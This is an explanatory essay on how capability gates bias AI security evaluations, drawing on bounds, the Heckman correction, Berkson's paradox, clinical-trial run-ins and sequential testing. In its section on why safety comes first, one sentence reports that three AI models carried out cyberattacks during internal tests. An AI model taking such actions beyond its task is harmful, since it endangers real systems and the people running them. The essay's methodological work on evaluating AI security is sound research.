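If none of the 60 is insecure (q = 0), the total is 8%, and if all of them are (q = 1), it is 68%. So the results alone show only that between 8% and 68% of the systems are insecure. The 20% that the evaluators would naturally report assumes q = 0.2.

The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of the systems have no result. Better attacks and more careful scoring would make the 20% figure more trustworthy but would not narrow the range. In the earlier example of Google's 20 models, only 3 had results on how well their safeguards hold, so the range would be 85 points wide.

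This also limits what anyone can say about trends. If 50 of 100 systems pass the gate next year and 5 of those are insecure, the reported failure rate will have halved, from 20% to 10%. But the possible range for the whole market will only have moved from 8–68% to 5–55%, so the true share of insecure systems could easily have gone up.

These bounds are wide, but an assumption about the untested systems can narrow them. McGregor and colleagues expect agents that fall short on robustness or confidentiality to be insecure as well. If the 60 untested systems are at least as insecure as the 40 tested ones, q is at least 0.2 and the range becomes 20–68%. Someone who believes that weak systems are mostly harmless would assume that q is at most 0.2, which gives 8–20%. Nearly all the disagreement about weak systems is about which assumption is closer to the truth, and the 40 security results can't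 show which one is.

Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He also notes that the data can't refute an assumption that is only about the missing outcomes. "Missing at random" is such an assumption, so a lack of contradicting results is not evidence for it.

The method gives an upper bound only if the outcome has a maximum, as a share does at 100%. If evaluators measured the average financial loss from an attack, there would be no upper bound, because the loss for even one of the 60 systems could in principle be any amount.

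### Heckman's correction

Economists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because they observe wages only for people who have jobs, and those people may differ from everyone else in ways that no survey records. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treated the resulting bias as a variable missing from a regression, and showed how to estimate that variable and include it. An earlier version of the paper applied the method to Heckman's own model of women's labour supply.

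The model has two equations. Let y be an AI agent's attack success rate, counting only attacks that make the agent send private data to the attacker. Let x be recorded facts that affect y, such as the type of agent, and let w be recorded facts that affect whether the agent passes the gate.

y = xβ + ε

The evaluators observe y only if wγ + ν ≥ 0

The coefficients β and γ measure how much each recorded fact matters, while ε and ν represent everything the records leave out. If careful engineering teams build agents that are both more capable and harder to attack, and nobody records which teams are careful, ν tends to be high when ε is low, so their correlation, ρ, is negative. The agents that pass will then have lower attack success rates than their recorded facts would predict.

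If ε and ν follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations σ and 1, the average among tested agents is

E(y | tested) = xβ + ρσ × λ(wγ), where λ(z) = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is also the agent's chance of passing. λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. The online guide Method Atlas describes the two-step version, in which an analyst first estimates each system's chance of passing from w, then calculates λ, then runs an ordinary regression on the tested systems with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

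If ρ = −0.5 and σ = 20 percentage points, then ρσ is −10. An agent with a 98% chance of passing has a λ of about 0.06, so the correction is only about half a point. An agent with a 16% chance has a λ of about 1.53. If its recorded facts predict an attack success rate of 40% and it passes, the model's estimate drops to about 25%, because an agent that passes despite a low chance probably has unrecorded strengths. For similar agents that fail, the estimate is about 43%. The method can therefore produce an estimate for untested systems, provided that the same equations hold for them.

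This method helps little when a strict gate uses a recorded score. The score then fully determines which systems get tested, so ν adds nothing, and the remaining problem is extrapolating to systems below the cutoff. The method is better suited to cases where scores are hidden, evaluators make exceptions or developers volunteer.

It also needs a variable that affects whether a system gets tested but has no direct effect on security, and such variables are hard to find. Economists call the assumption of no direct effect an exclusion restriction. Without such a variable, the same facts predict both passing and security, and λ is just a function of those facts. λ is also nearly linear over the range that matters, falling from 1.53 to 0.80 to 0.29 as z goes from −1 to 0 to 1, so a regression can't easily separate its effect from the direct effect of the same facts. Any result then depends on the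 assumption that the errors are exactly normally distributed.

Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, note that a credible variable of this kind is often difficult to find. Many researchers use the method anyway. *Misaccounting for endogeneity* reviewed 165 relevant papers published from 1995 to 2016 in leading journals on strategy and organizations, and only 54 claimed to have a valid exclusion restriction. In its simulations, the correction without such a restriction was often less reliable than ordinary regression with no correction. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, strongly recommends checking for this overlap between variables before choosing a method.

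### Does AI evaluation have a suitable variable?

The candidates are mostly poor because they may also be related to security. A model's price affects whether a small laboratory can afford to test it, but price is also related to size, which may affect security. The 30-day retention rule kept one evaluator from testing Claude Fable 5, but a developer that keeps prompts to watch for misuse may also make models that are more or less secure than other developers' models. The evaluators' budget in a given month is a somewhat better candidate. A system that arrives just after a grant is more likely to be tested, and the timing of the grant has nothing to do with that system's defences. But attacks and defences change quickly, so the month itself could still be related to security.

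The most promising candidate is random variation in the gate score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that a model's score can shift by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. An agent that averages 59% will sometimes score 61% and pass, and a lucky run has no effect on how the agent later handles a poisoned email. Evaluators can see which agents passed by luck if they repeat the capability test several times. Changing the software around the model can move a score by more than 5 points, but the software may also affect how easily attackers get in, so this variation isn't luck in the same sense.

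However, luck provides information only about systems near the cutoff, not the weakest ones, because an agent that averages 20% won't reach 60% however often it tries. Evaluators can solve this cleanly by creating the variable themselves, choosing some failing systems at random for a security test.

Analysts without such a variable can still report how uncertain their results are. Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021), in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models*, provide software that fixes the correlation ρ at values the analyst picks, to show how much the estimate changes. Honoré and Hu drop both the exclusion restriction and the bell-curve assumption, and accept a range instead of a single number. In one of their constructed examples, where the true effect is 1, their method gives a range of 0.63 to 1.00, while an older method with weaker assumptions gives 0.39 to 1.24.

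### Relations among the tested systems

Besides estimating how many systems are insecure, people use security results to judge whether more capable systems are more secure. A gate can distort that judgment even if they care only about the systems that passed.

Suppose that the correlation between capability and attack success across all systems is −0.5, so more capable systems tend to be harder to attack. Evaluators test only the most capable 30%. If both quantities are normally distributed, the correlation among the tested systems weakens to about −0.28.

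The reason is that a correlation compares the variation that capability explains with the variation it doesn't. Selecting on capability leaves the slope of the line alone, and it leaves the scatter around the line alone. It cuts only the spread of capability scores. Let u be the standard deviation of capability among the tested systems, divided by the standard deviation among all systems. The explained variation falls from ρ² to ρ²u², the unexplained part stays at 1 − ρ², and the correlation among the tested becomes

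r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the top 30% of a normal distribution, the variance formula in the textbook chapter *Censored and Truncated Data* gives a u of about 0.514. Then r = −0.257 / √0.816, or about −0.28. Capability accounts for 8% of the variation in attack success among the tested systems, compared with 25% in the full population.

With 30 tested systems, a correlation of −0.28 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. A careful researcher would therefore report no clear relation between capability and security, even though the relation is fairly strong when the systems excluded by the gate are counted. Anyone who reads such a correlation should check how far down the capability range the tested systems went.

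Running the formula backwards recovers the original −0.5 only if u is known and the line stays straight below the cut. Calculating u requires the capability scores of the systems that failed, so those scores are worth publishing even without security results.

### Refusals and Berkson's paradox

The formula assumes that the gate selects on capability. In practice it selects on a measured score, which can be low because a system refused tasks it could have done.

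That can produce Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in hospital data in 1946. When two unrelated traits both affect who gets selected, they become related among the selected. Here the traits are ability and caution. In a hypothetical example, 100 systems are split into four equal groups, with a gate at 70%. An attack succeeds if it makes a system leak data, and the success rate depends only on caution.

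| Success on tasks attempted | Tasks refused | Capability score | Passes? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 95% | Yes | 40% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | Yes | 10% |
| 80% | None | 80% | Yes | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | No | 10% |

Half of all the systems are cautious, compared with only a third of those that pass. The 25 systems that fail are as capable as the 25 in the row above them and far more secure. The average attack success rate is 30% among the tested systems and 25% among all systems, so testing only the systems that pass makes the whole group look less secure than it is.

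The gate also creates a false relation between ability and security. Across all 100 systems, attacks succeed 25% of the time regardless of ability. Among those that pass, attacks succeed 25% of the time against the more able systems and 40% of the time against the less able ones. This difference arises because a cautious system needs extra ability to pass the gate, but a researcher might conclude that ability makes systems safer. Selection can therefore make a relation look stronger or weaker, and a reader can't tell which to expect without knowing how the evaluators scored refusals.

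Refusals are now common enough to change scores substantially. Anthropic screens prompts to Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, which are filters that look for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. Through the model's programming interface, a flagged prompt gets a refusal. Evaluators can then send the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or score it as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used Opus 4.8 as the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this setup scored 93.18% and ranked second, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. With refusals scored as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

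The higher figure partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance, so it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone either. The choice of figure hardly matters for a broad gate, because the overall Vals Index moved only from 75.14% to 74.92%. It does matter for gates on science or security skills, which are the most likely to lead to tests for dangerous abilities.

Leaving out the refused tasks doesn't remove selection bias. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks that it handled alone, but the refusals had removed much of the science from that set.

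The September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, come close to a natural experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 79.03% if tasks that needed help from a fallback model count as failures. Fable would fail an 80% gate under the stricter scoring. Mythos would presumably pass, because it has the same abilities and fewer safeguards. Evaluators would then run the security test on Mythos, which has restricted access, and skip Fable, which the public uses.

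The effect was largest on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks needed a fallback and the stricter scoring cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Extra caution can lower a score even with a fallback in place. When Fable 5 returned with an additional cybersecurity classifier, Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, found that the model scored about 10 points lower on software engineering than in June.

Benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, by default counts a refusal as a failure even in two categories where refusing is the correct response, though it also releases scores that credit those refusals. *PentestEval* (2025), which measures how well models can break into computers, reruns refused tasks and leaves the refusals out of the capability score. That is better practice for a gate meant to measure ability. It was also easy to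 do there, because only 6 of 648 runs in the stages that produce attack code ended in a refusal. Rerunning the same prompt won't help much when a classifier blocks it every time. Publishing the refusal rate next to the score would at least let readers distinguish refusal from inability.

### Filling in incomplete score tables

AI researchers often have a table with scores missing in many places, rather than a single gate that determines which scores are missing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* assembled public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and tried to predict the many missing scores from a few known ones. This is feasible because the table is "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark reproduce most of the pattern. The aim is a rough estimate of a model's score, which is often all that a developer needs.

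A related family of methods, item response theory, comes from educational testing and estimates ability from whichever questions a test-taker answered. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 1 has a 69% chance, and one with an ability of −1 has a 31% chance. Because the method allows for difficulty, a model that happened to face hard questions doesn't lose out.

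Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested how well such methods work under each of Rubin's categories of missing data. They simulated 1,000 models answering 1,000 questions, so they knew the models' true abilities. They then deleted answers in different ways and repeated each design 50 times.

For data missing completely at random, they deleted up to 80% of the answers at random. Accuracy fell as more answers were deleted, and most of the methods did about equally well. For data missing at random, they deleted answers more often towards the bottom and right of the table, and the results were similar. For data missing not at random, they chose questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them. The widely used program mirt then produced no estimates, while their own method still ranked the models accurately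 and ran fastest.

The gaps in these simulations were scattered, so that last result is encouraging for patchy leaderboards but doesn't carry over to a gate. In the missing-at-random design, when half the table is missing, the chance that a given answer is missing ranges from about 27% in one corner to 73% in the other. Every model therefore keeps plenty of answers, and overlap holds throughout. Behind a capability gate, every system that failed has a 100% chance of missing its security result. The method could estimate those systems' ability from their capability results, but its estimate of how ability relates to security would come entirely from the systems that passed.

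Qu and colleagues are also a little inconsistent about refusals. They list safety refusals among the external failures that they treat as missing completely at random, but also give safety mechanisms as a reason for data missing not at random. The second description fits the evidence better, because Fable 5's refusals were far from random. It refused nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity.

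Adding security results to such a table would create another problem. Qu and colleagues follow the usual practice of requiring *a* to be at least zero, so greater ability can never reduce the chance of a correct answer. This is sensible for mathematics questions, but if "resisted the attack" counts as a correct answer, the model's estimates can never show a weaker system to be more secure, even when it is safer because it is too incompetent to do what the attacker wants.

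## What do clinical trials show about the order of tests?

Drug trials are gated evaluations too, but they start with safety. A new drug generally goes through three phases of testing in people before it goes on sale, and a drug that does badly in one phase usually goes no further. Researchers first find out what dose people can tolerate, and only later whether the drug works. A capability gate reverses this order, testing what a model can do before testing whether it is safe.

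### What each phase decides

The US definitions of the trial phases are in *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The shares of drugs that move on to the next phase come from *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Phase | Usual number of people | What researchers want to know | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises | About 70% |
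| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug works for a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 25–30% |

At these rates, if 100 drugs enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass phase 3. Phase 3 provides most of the safety data, because smaller trials can miss less common side effects. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, the chance of at least one case is 8% among 80 people taking the drug and 95% among 3,000.

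So about 77 of the 100 drugs never get a thorough safety study, often because they didn't seem to work. A capability gate leaves a similar gap in AI evaluations. The gap is far less harmful for drugs because a company generally can't sell a drug that dropped out of trials, whereas an airline can still deploy a booking agent that failed someone's capability test.

FDA's *E8(R1) General Considerations for Clinical Studies* (2022) calls the phases "a description and not a requirement" and allows researchers to overlap or combine them. A phase can also contain its own gate, as in Simon's two-stage design, which stops a trial early if too few of the first patients respond.

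### Why safety comes first

Drug researchers start with safety because even the first test exposes someone to the drug. An efficacy trial needs hundreds of patients, and running it first would give all of them a dose nobody knew was tolerable. The FDA therefore makes protecting participants the first priority in early studies and expects enough laboratory and animal evidence to justify the first human dose.

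Whether this reasoning applies to AI depends on where the test takes place. If a booking agent sells a first-class ticket for $1 on a simulated airline website, the evaluators can reset the website, so testing capability first does no harm. But if they give the agent a real customer's account, a working credit card or the only copy of someone's files, the capability test itself puts those things at risk. It then makes sense for evaluators to do as the drug researchers did and start the agent with read-only access or a small spending limit, see what it does, and then allow more. Some proposed AI protocols put security first. Simulated tests can also affect real systems, as Anthropic found when three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

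Phase 1 trials are only a partial model for AI security testing because they test for harm from the drug itself, not from someone tampering with it. This is more like checking whether an agent deletes files by accident than whether it resists prompt injection. A very low dose may also look safe only because it has no effect, so researchers raise the dose step by step. Similarly, an agent tested with one attempt and no tools may look safe only because it can do so little.

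### Run-in periods

Many trials have another gate just before randomization, the random assignment of patients to treatments. During a run-in period, patients take the drug or a placebo for a few weeks, and the researchers keep only those who take their pills reliably, tolerate the drug or respond to it. *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) examined how this selection affects the results.

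One of their examples is the Physicians' Health Study, which began in 1982 and tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks in male American doctors. After an 18-week run-in, the researchers dropped the 33% of doctors who hadn't followed the pill schedule well enough. Among the rest, aspirin cut the rate of heart attacks by 44%.

That comparison is valid. Chance decided which of the remaining doctors got aspirin, so the two groups were alike in other respects. But the 44% describes people who reliably take their pills. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues recalculated it for everyone who entered the run-in, assuming that aspirin would have done nothing for the doctors who were dropped:

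relative risk = 0.56 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.33 ≈ 0.71

The reduction falls from 44% to 29%, and the number of men who must take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack rises from 541 to 807. Doctors can't just use the better figure for reliable patients, because they are bad at predicting which patients will take their pills.

Side-effect rates suffer more directly. In an Australian and New Zealand trial of carvedilol, a drug for heart failure, 442 eligible patients first took the drug for two to three weeks, and the researchers dropped the 6% who couldn't tolerate it. Of the 207 patients who then got carvedilol in the main trial, 14.5% stopped because of side effects. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 27 early dropouts to these 207 patients and got 24.4%. That seems too high, because the 27 came from all 442 patients. If 6.1% drop out during the run-in and 14.5% of the others drop out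 later, the total is

6.1% + 93.9% × 14.5% ≈ 19.7%

which is still more than a third above the reported rate.

In a larger American trial, carvedilol looked easier to tolerate than a placebo. Adverse reactions led 5.7% of patients on the drug to stop taking it, compared with 7.8% on the placebo. But 67 patients had already left during the run-in because of adverse events, including seven who died. Counting the 60 nonfatal cases against the drug makes its rate higher than the placebo's, at 5.1 events per 1,000 patient-weeks compared with 2.8. This is the worst case for the drug, since some of these patients would have got worse anyway and the run-in had no placebo group to show how many. The trial's main finding, that patients on carvedilol died less often, holds even with all seven deaths counted against the drug.

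The closest parallel to a capability gate is a trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its researchers gave the drug to 632 patients and randomized only the 215 who improved. This exaggerates the benefit for patients in general. It also distorts the side-effect rate, but Pablos-Méndez and colleagues point out that the direction is unknown. Patients who don't respond might be frailer and have more side effects, or they might hardly react to the drug at all and have fewer. People similarly disagree about whether weak AI systems cause more problems or fewer.

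Suppose evaluators randomly choose which of the 40 AI systems that passed the capability gate get a filter against prompt injection. Attackers extract private data in 30% of attempts without the filter and 10% with it. That is good evidence that the filter helps systems like these 40. But the 30% isn't an estimate for the 60 systems that failed the gate, and the filter's effect on them might be larger or smaller.

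A run-in can also make a trial more useful if it matches what happens in practice. In the 1980s, many heart specialists tried drugs on patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and continued the treatment only if the heartbeat improved. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial copied this by randomizing only patients whose heartbeat had improved on a drug. More patients died on the drugs than on placebo, and doctors couldn't dismiss the result by saying the drugs hadn't worked on those patients. Similarly, if an airline deploys only the agents that pass its gate, testing only those agents afterward can give it more useful results.

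### How much do run-ins change in practice?

Clinical trials show less about the order of tests than the examples suggest, at least for comparisons between treatments. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 trials of heart drugs that used a run-in with 111 that didn't. The drugs cut cardiovascular events by 17% in the trials with a run-in and 12% in those without, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no significant difference in how much the drugs raised the rate of stopping treatment because of side effects, though the uncertainty there was large.

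Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues (2019), in *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia*, thought run-ins might have hidden some side effects. Antipsychotics multiplied the odds of drowsiness by 2.8 in trials with a run-in and by 3.5 in trials without one. But the second figure comes from four trials and could plausibly be from 1.2 to 10.7. Only two of the 35 trials they studied used the drug during the run-in, and a run-in without the drug can't screen out people who react badly to it.

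These studies are reassuring about relative effects, meaning how patients on a drug compare with patients on a placebo. But a rate like carvedilol's 14.5% still omits side effects from the run-in. The patients who leave can also be quite different from those who stay. *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure* reports that about 20% of participants in PARADIGM-HF, a large heart-failure trial, stopped during the run-in, and that those with low blood pressure or more severe disease were more likely to stop.

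Researchers have a good reason to accept this. In ASCEND, a trial conducted by mail, more than 40% of the people who entered the run-in were never randomized, mostly because they were unwilling to continue or didn't return questionnaires. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* argues that including them would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power". Even a good drug may appear to do nothing if nearly half the participants don't take their pills.

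Researchers can find out what a run-in removes by keeping the people who would have failed it. *Randomized controlled trials*, a paper on who fails run-ins, describes a trial of the cholesterol drug lovastatin that did this. Cholesterol fell 17.8% less in those patients than in the more reliable ones, and including them lowered the drug's overall measured effect by 5.2%. Without such a check, readers at least need to know how many people left and why. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues asked journals to consider requiring these details, but *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, a later review, found that public reporting was still incomplete.

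### When the outcome doesn't exist

A run-in removes people before randomization, so the groups stay comparable. Losing people after randomization is a greater threat to the comparison, because the treatment may affect who is left.

Suppose a cancer drug saves some very ill patients who would otherwise have died. They survive in poor health, which lowers the average quality of life among survivors, so the drug appears to make people feel worse. Researchers can't fix this by tracking down the missing results. As the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) notes, "Measurements after a subject dies do not exist." Statisticians call this problem truncation by death.

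In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed handling such problems with principal stratification, which sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, including the one they didn't get. In 2006, Rubin discussed using it for truncation by death.

| | Would survive without the drug | Would die without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with the drug** | Survives either way | Saved by the drug |
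| **Would die with the drug** | Killed by the drug | Dies either way |

Only patients who would survive either way have a quality of life both with and without the drug, so the drug's effect on quality of life is defined only for them. Researchers can't identify these patients, because a treated patient who lives might have died without the drug or might have lived anyway. Comparing treated survivors with untreated survivors doesn't solve this, because it mixes the drug's effect with differences between the patients in the two groups.

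The same thing happens when only one of two versions of an AI system can complete a task. Suppose a company gives an old and a new version the same 100 programming tasks.

| | New version's program works | New version's program doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version's program works** | 40 tasks | 0 tasks |
| **Old version's program doesn't work** | 30 tasks | 30 tasks |

On the 40 tasks that both versions completed, reviewers find security holes in 10 of the old version's programs (25%) and 8 of the new version's (20%). The new version also completed 30 tasks that the old version couldn't, and 15 of those programs have holes. Including them raises the new version's rate to 23 of 70 (33%), which makes it look less secure than the old version. Nobody can compare the two versions' security in use on those 30 tasks, because only the new version produced working programs.

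The 15 holes are still real. If the company puts every working program online, switching to the new version will leave it with 23 insecure programs instead of 10. The new version writes safer code on comparable tasks but creates more risk because it can do more.

AI evaluators have an easier job here than doctors because they can give both versions the same task and see which complete it. They should still run each version several times, since a version that completes a task in half its runs can't be assigned to one fixed cell of the table.

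### Deciding in advance what to estimate

E9(R1) is a guideline written by the drug regulators and companies of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) and adopted by the FDA. Researchers who follow it define an estimand, a precise description of the effect they want to estimate, before they design a trial. They also decide how to treat intercurrent events, such as death, stopping the drug or taking an extra medicine. These events happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists.

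The guideline describes five strategies, which also work for an AI agent under attack.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final result even if the patient took an extra medicine | Use the final result even if a human stepped in |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if no extra medicine had been available | Estimate the result if there had been no time limit |
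| Composite | Count death as a treatment failure | Count a refusal as a resisted attack |
| While on treatment | Measure symptoms until the patient dies | Count what the attacker achieved before the run stopped |
| Principal stratum | Compare treatments in patients who would survive on either one | Compare versions on tasks that both would complete |

The choice can change the result a lot. In the earlier example of 200 runs under attack, counting both refusals and timeouts as resisted attacks gives an attack success rate of 7.5%. Counting the 30 timeouts as successes, because the attack might have been about to work, gives 22.5%. Either could be reasonable. Stating the estimand in advance prevents evaluators from picking the one they like after seeing the results.

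Some strategies don't suit some events. The treatment policy strategy doesn't work for deaths, because there is no later result to use. FDA is also wary of estimating how patients would have done if a bad reaction hadn't made them stop taking a drug, since being unable to tolerate the drug may be a sign that it won't help them. Similarly, an airline whose booking agent crashes every day has little use for an estimate of how secure the agent would be if it never crashed.

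ICH training material separates these events from ordinary missing data. If researchers lose touch with a patient who moves away, the result is missing, and they have to deal with the gap in their analysis. This distinction resembles the earlier one between unmeasured and undefined results, and it isn't always clear, even to specialists. In *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), EIWG, a group working on how to apply the guideline, describes a disagreement over whether certain outcomes exist and asks for clarification.

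### Verification bias

Doctors often use a cheap screening test to decide who gets a definitive one. A woman with a suspicious mammogram may get a biopsy, while a woman with a clear one usually doesn't. If researchers judge the mammogram only by the women who had biopsies, they leave out most of the cancers it missed, so the mammogram looks better at finding cancer than it is. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this verification bias and a way to correct for it.

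A capability gate creates the same problem when we ask how many insecure systems an evaluation catches. Suppose 24 of the 60 untested systems in the earlier example are insecure.

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the gate and got a security test | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Failed the gate and got no security test | 24 | 36 | 60 |

The pipeline caught 8 of the 32 insecure systems, or 25%. The rate looks like 100% to the evaluators because the only insecure systems they know about are the ones the pipeline caught. They can't use that figure to estimate the true rate, since it would be 100% even if all 60 untested systems were insecure, in which case the pipeline would have caught only 8 of 68, or 12%.

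Begg and Greenes's correction scales up from people who got the definitive test despite a negative screening result. If evaluators tested a random 15 of the 60 failing systems and found 6 insecure, they would estimate that 24 of the 60 are insecure. The correction can't be applied when a gate is strict, because no failing system gets the second test.

### Learning from selective labels

Machine learning researchers call a related problem selective labels. A model learns from cases with a recorded right answer (the label), but an earlier decision determined which cases have one. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer found an example in heart disease (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

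Schubert and colleagues trained three AI models to predict from electrocardiograms which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass, using only data from patients who had undergone an invasive test of their arteries. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient with the bad outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored only 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death or another major cardiovascular event within 30 days, which means they tended to rank patients who had such an event as safer than those who didn't.

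A patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram usually doesn't get the invasive test unless something else is worrying, such as chest pain or a suspicious blood result. The models had no data on those other concerns. Among the tested patients, a normal electrocardiogram could therefore be associated with serious disease, and a model could learn to treat it as a sign of disease.

Part of the drop might come from using different outcomes for the two groups. But Schubert and colleagues also ran a simulation with the same outcome for both, and the ranking still reversed when testing was selective enough. Reweighting the tested cases prevented the reversal when the weights were based on the true chances of being tested, which depended on the hidden signs, but not when they were based only on the information available to the model.

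A company could make the same mistake when training a model to predict which AI agents are insecure. If the only low scorers with security results were the password-leaking agents from the earlier example, the model would learn that low scorers are nearly always insecure.

Filling in missing results carelessly leads to the opposite mistake. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied medical data in which researchers count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women for heart disease too rarely, a model trained on the data may recommend too few tests for women, and the next dataset will have the same gap. A company that records untested agents as secure could end up in the same loop, where its model advises against security tests for weak agents because earlier weak agents had no recorded failures.

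Chang and Wiens's method estimates untested patients' results instead of assuming those patients are healthy. In their experiments, this reduced the bias without making the predictions less accurate overall. But the method still needs overlap, and they warn that sharp testing thresholds weaken it. A strict capability gate has the same effect.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

AI evaluators have less excuse than doctors for leaving results blank, because they can restart a crashed agent, restore its files and give it more time, whereas doctors can't revive a patient who died. Evaluators can also attack the same agent thousands of times without hurting anyone, as long as the test environment is properly sealed.

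Copying also creates a problem that drug trials don't have. Each patient in a trial is a different person, but a hundred AI agents may run on only five or six underlying models. If 30 of the 40 tested agents share a model, one flaw in it could decide most of the results, and the tests would provide much less information than tests of 40 unrelated agents. An attacker who finds that flaw can use it against every agent built on the model.

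AI systems also change much faster than drugs. The pill a pharmacy sells contains the same active ingredient patients took in phase 3, but a developer can give a booking agent a new model or access to customers' email overnight. An agent that failed the capability gate in March might then pass it in April, and the security results for agents that passed in March may no longer apply.

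## How often does a gate turn away a system that should have been tested?

Suppose a booking agent can do 55% of the tasks an airline cares about, and the airline tests the security of every agent that scores at least 50%. This agent should get a security test. But if evaluators score it on only 20 tasks, it will fail the gate about one time in four by chance.

### Bad luck on a short test

The agent fails if it solves nine or fewer of the 20 tasks. If each task is an independent 55% chance, the probability of that is

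P(fail) = sum over k from 0 to 9 of C(20, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(20−k) ≈ 0.25

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks it solves. Luck also lets through agents that should have failed.

| Tasks in the gate | A 55% agent fails | A 45% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 41% |
| 20 | 25% | 41% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 400 | 2% | 3% |

With 20 tasks, counting exactly half as a pass helps the weaker agent. For a safety gate, though, turning away the 55% agent is usually the worse mistake, because nobody finds out how secure it is. Letting the 45% agent through only means the evaluators run an extra security test.

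Small gates are common because running agents is expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) studied ten public agent benchmarks, with 45 to 607 tasks each, and tried to estimate success rates from as little as a tenth of each benchmark's tasks. For the smallest benchmark, that is four or five tasks. Choosing them cleverly may give a better estimate than drawing them at random, but a pass-or-fail decision based on five tasks would still be very unreliable.

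### Stopping once the answer is clear

Abraham Wald, the statistician in the aircraft story, devised the sequential probability ratio test to reach reliable decisions with fewer trials. The tester checks the evidence after every result and stops as soon as it is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies this method to AI agents as an alternative to a fixed test of about 109 trials.

Evaluators who want to run a gate this way first choose two success rates, for example 60% for an agent that ought to pass and 40% for one that ought to fail. They also choose two error rates. α is the chance of failing a 60% agent, and β is the chance of passing a 40% agent. After s successes and f failures, they calculate

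R = (0.4^s × 0.6^f) / (0.6^s × 0.4^f) = 1.5^(f − s)

which is how many times likelier those results are from a 40% agent than from a 60% agent. The rule is then:

- Fail the agent if R is at least (1 − β) / α.
- Pass it if R is at most β / (1 − α).
- Otherwise, give it another task.

If both error rates are 5%, the two boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Since 1.5^7 is about 17 and 1.5^8 is about 26, the evaluators can count successes and failures instead of using the formula. The agent passes once it has eight more successes than failures, and fails once it has eight more failures than successes.

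A 60% agent needs 37 tasks on average for a decision, compared with about 65 in a fixed test with the same 5% error rates. A 90% agent needs only about 10. The savings disappear for borderline agents, since a 50% agent needs 64 tasks on average and sometimes far more. Our 55% agent still fails 17% of the time. For agents at exactly the two chosen rates, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low can use fewer tasks on average.

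The error rates don't have to be equal. Evaluators who worry more about missing a security test than about paying for an unnecessary one could set α to 1% and β to 20%. An agent then passes when it has four more successes than failures, and fails only when it has eleven more failures than successes. A 60% agent gets a decision after about 19 tasks on average and almost always passes, but about a fifth of the 40% agents pass too.

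The tasks have to come in random order, because an agent that gets the ten hardest first may fail the gate before it reaches any it can do. The method suits repeated runs of one task even better. *ConSol* (2025) uses it when asking a language model the same question many times, and stops once one of the two most frequent answers clearly leads.

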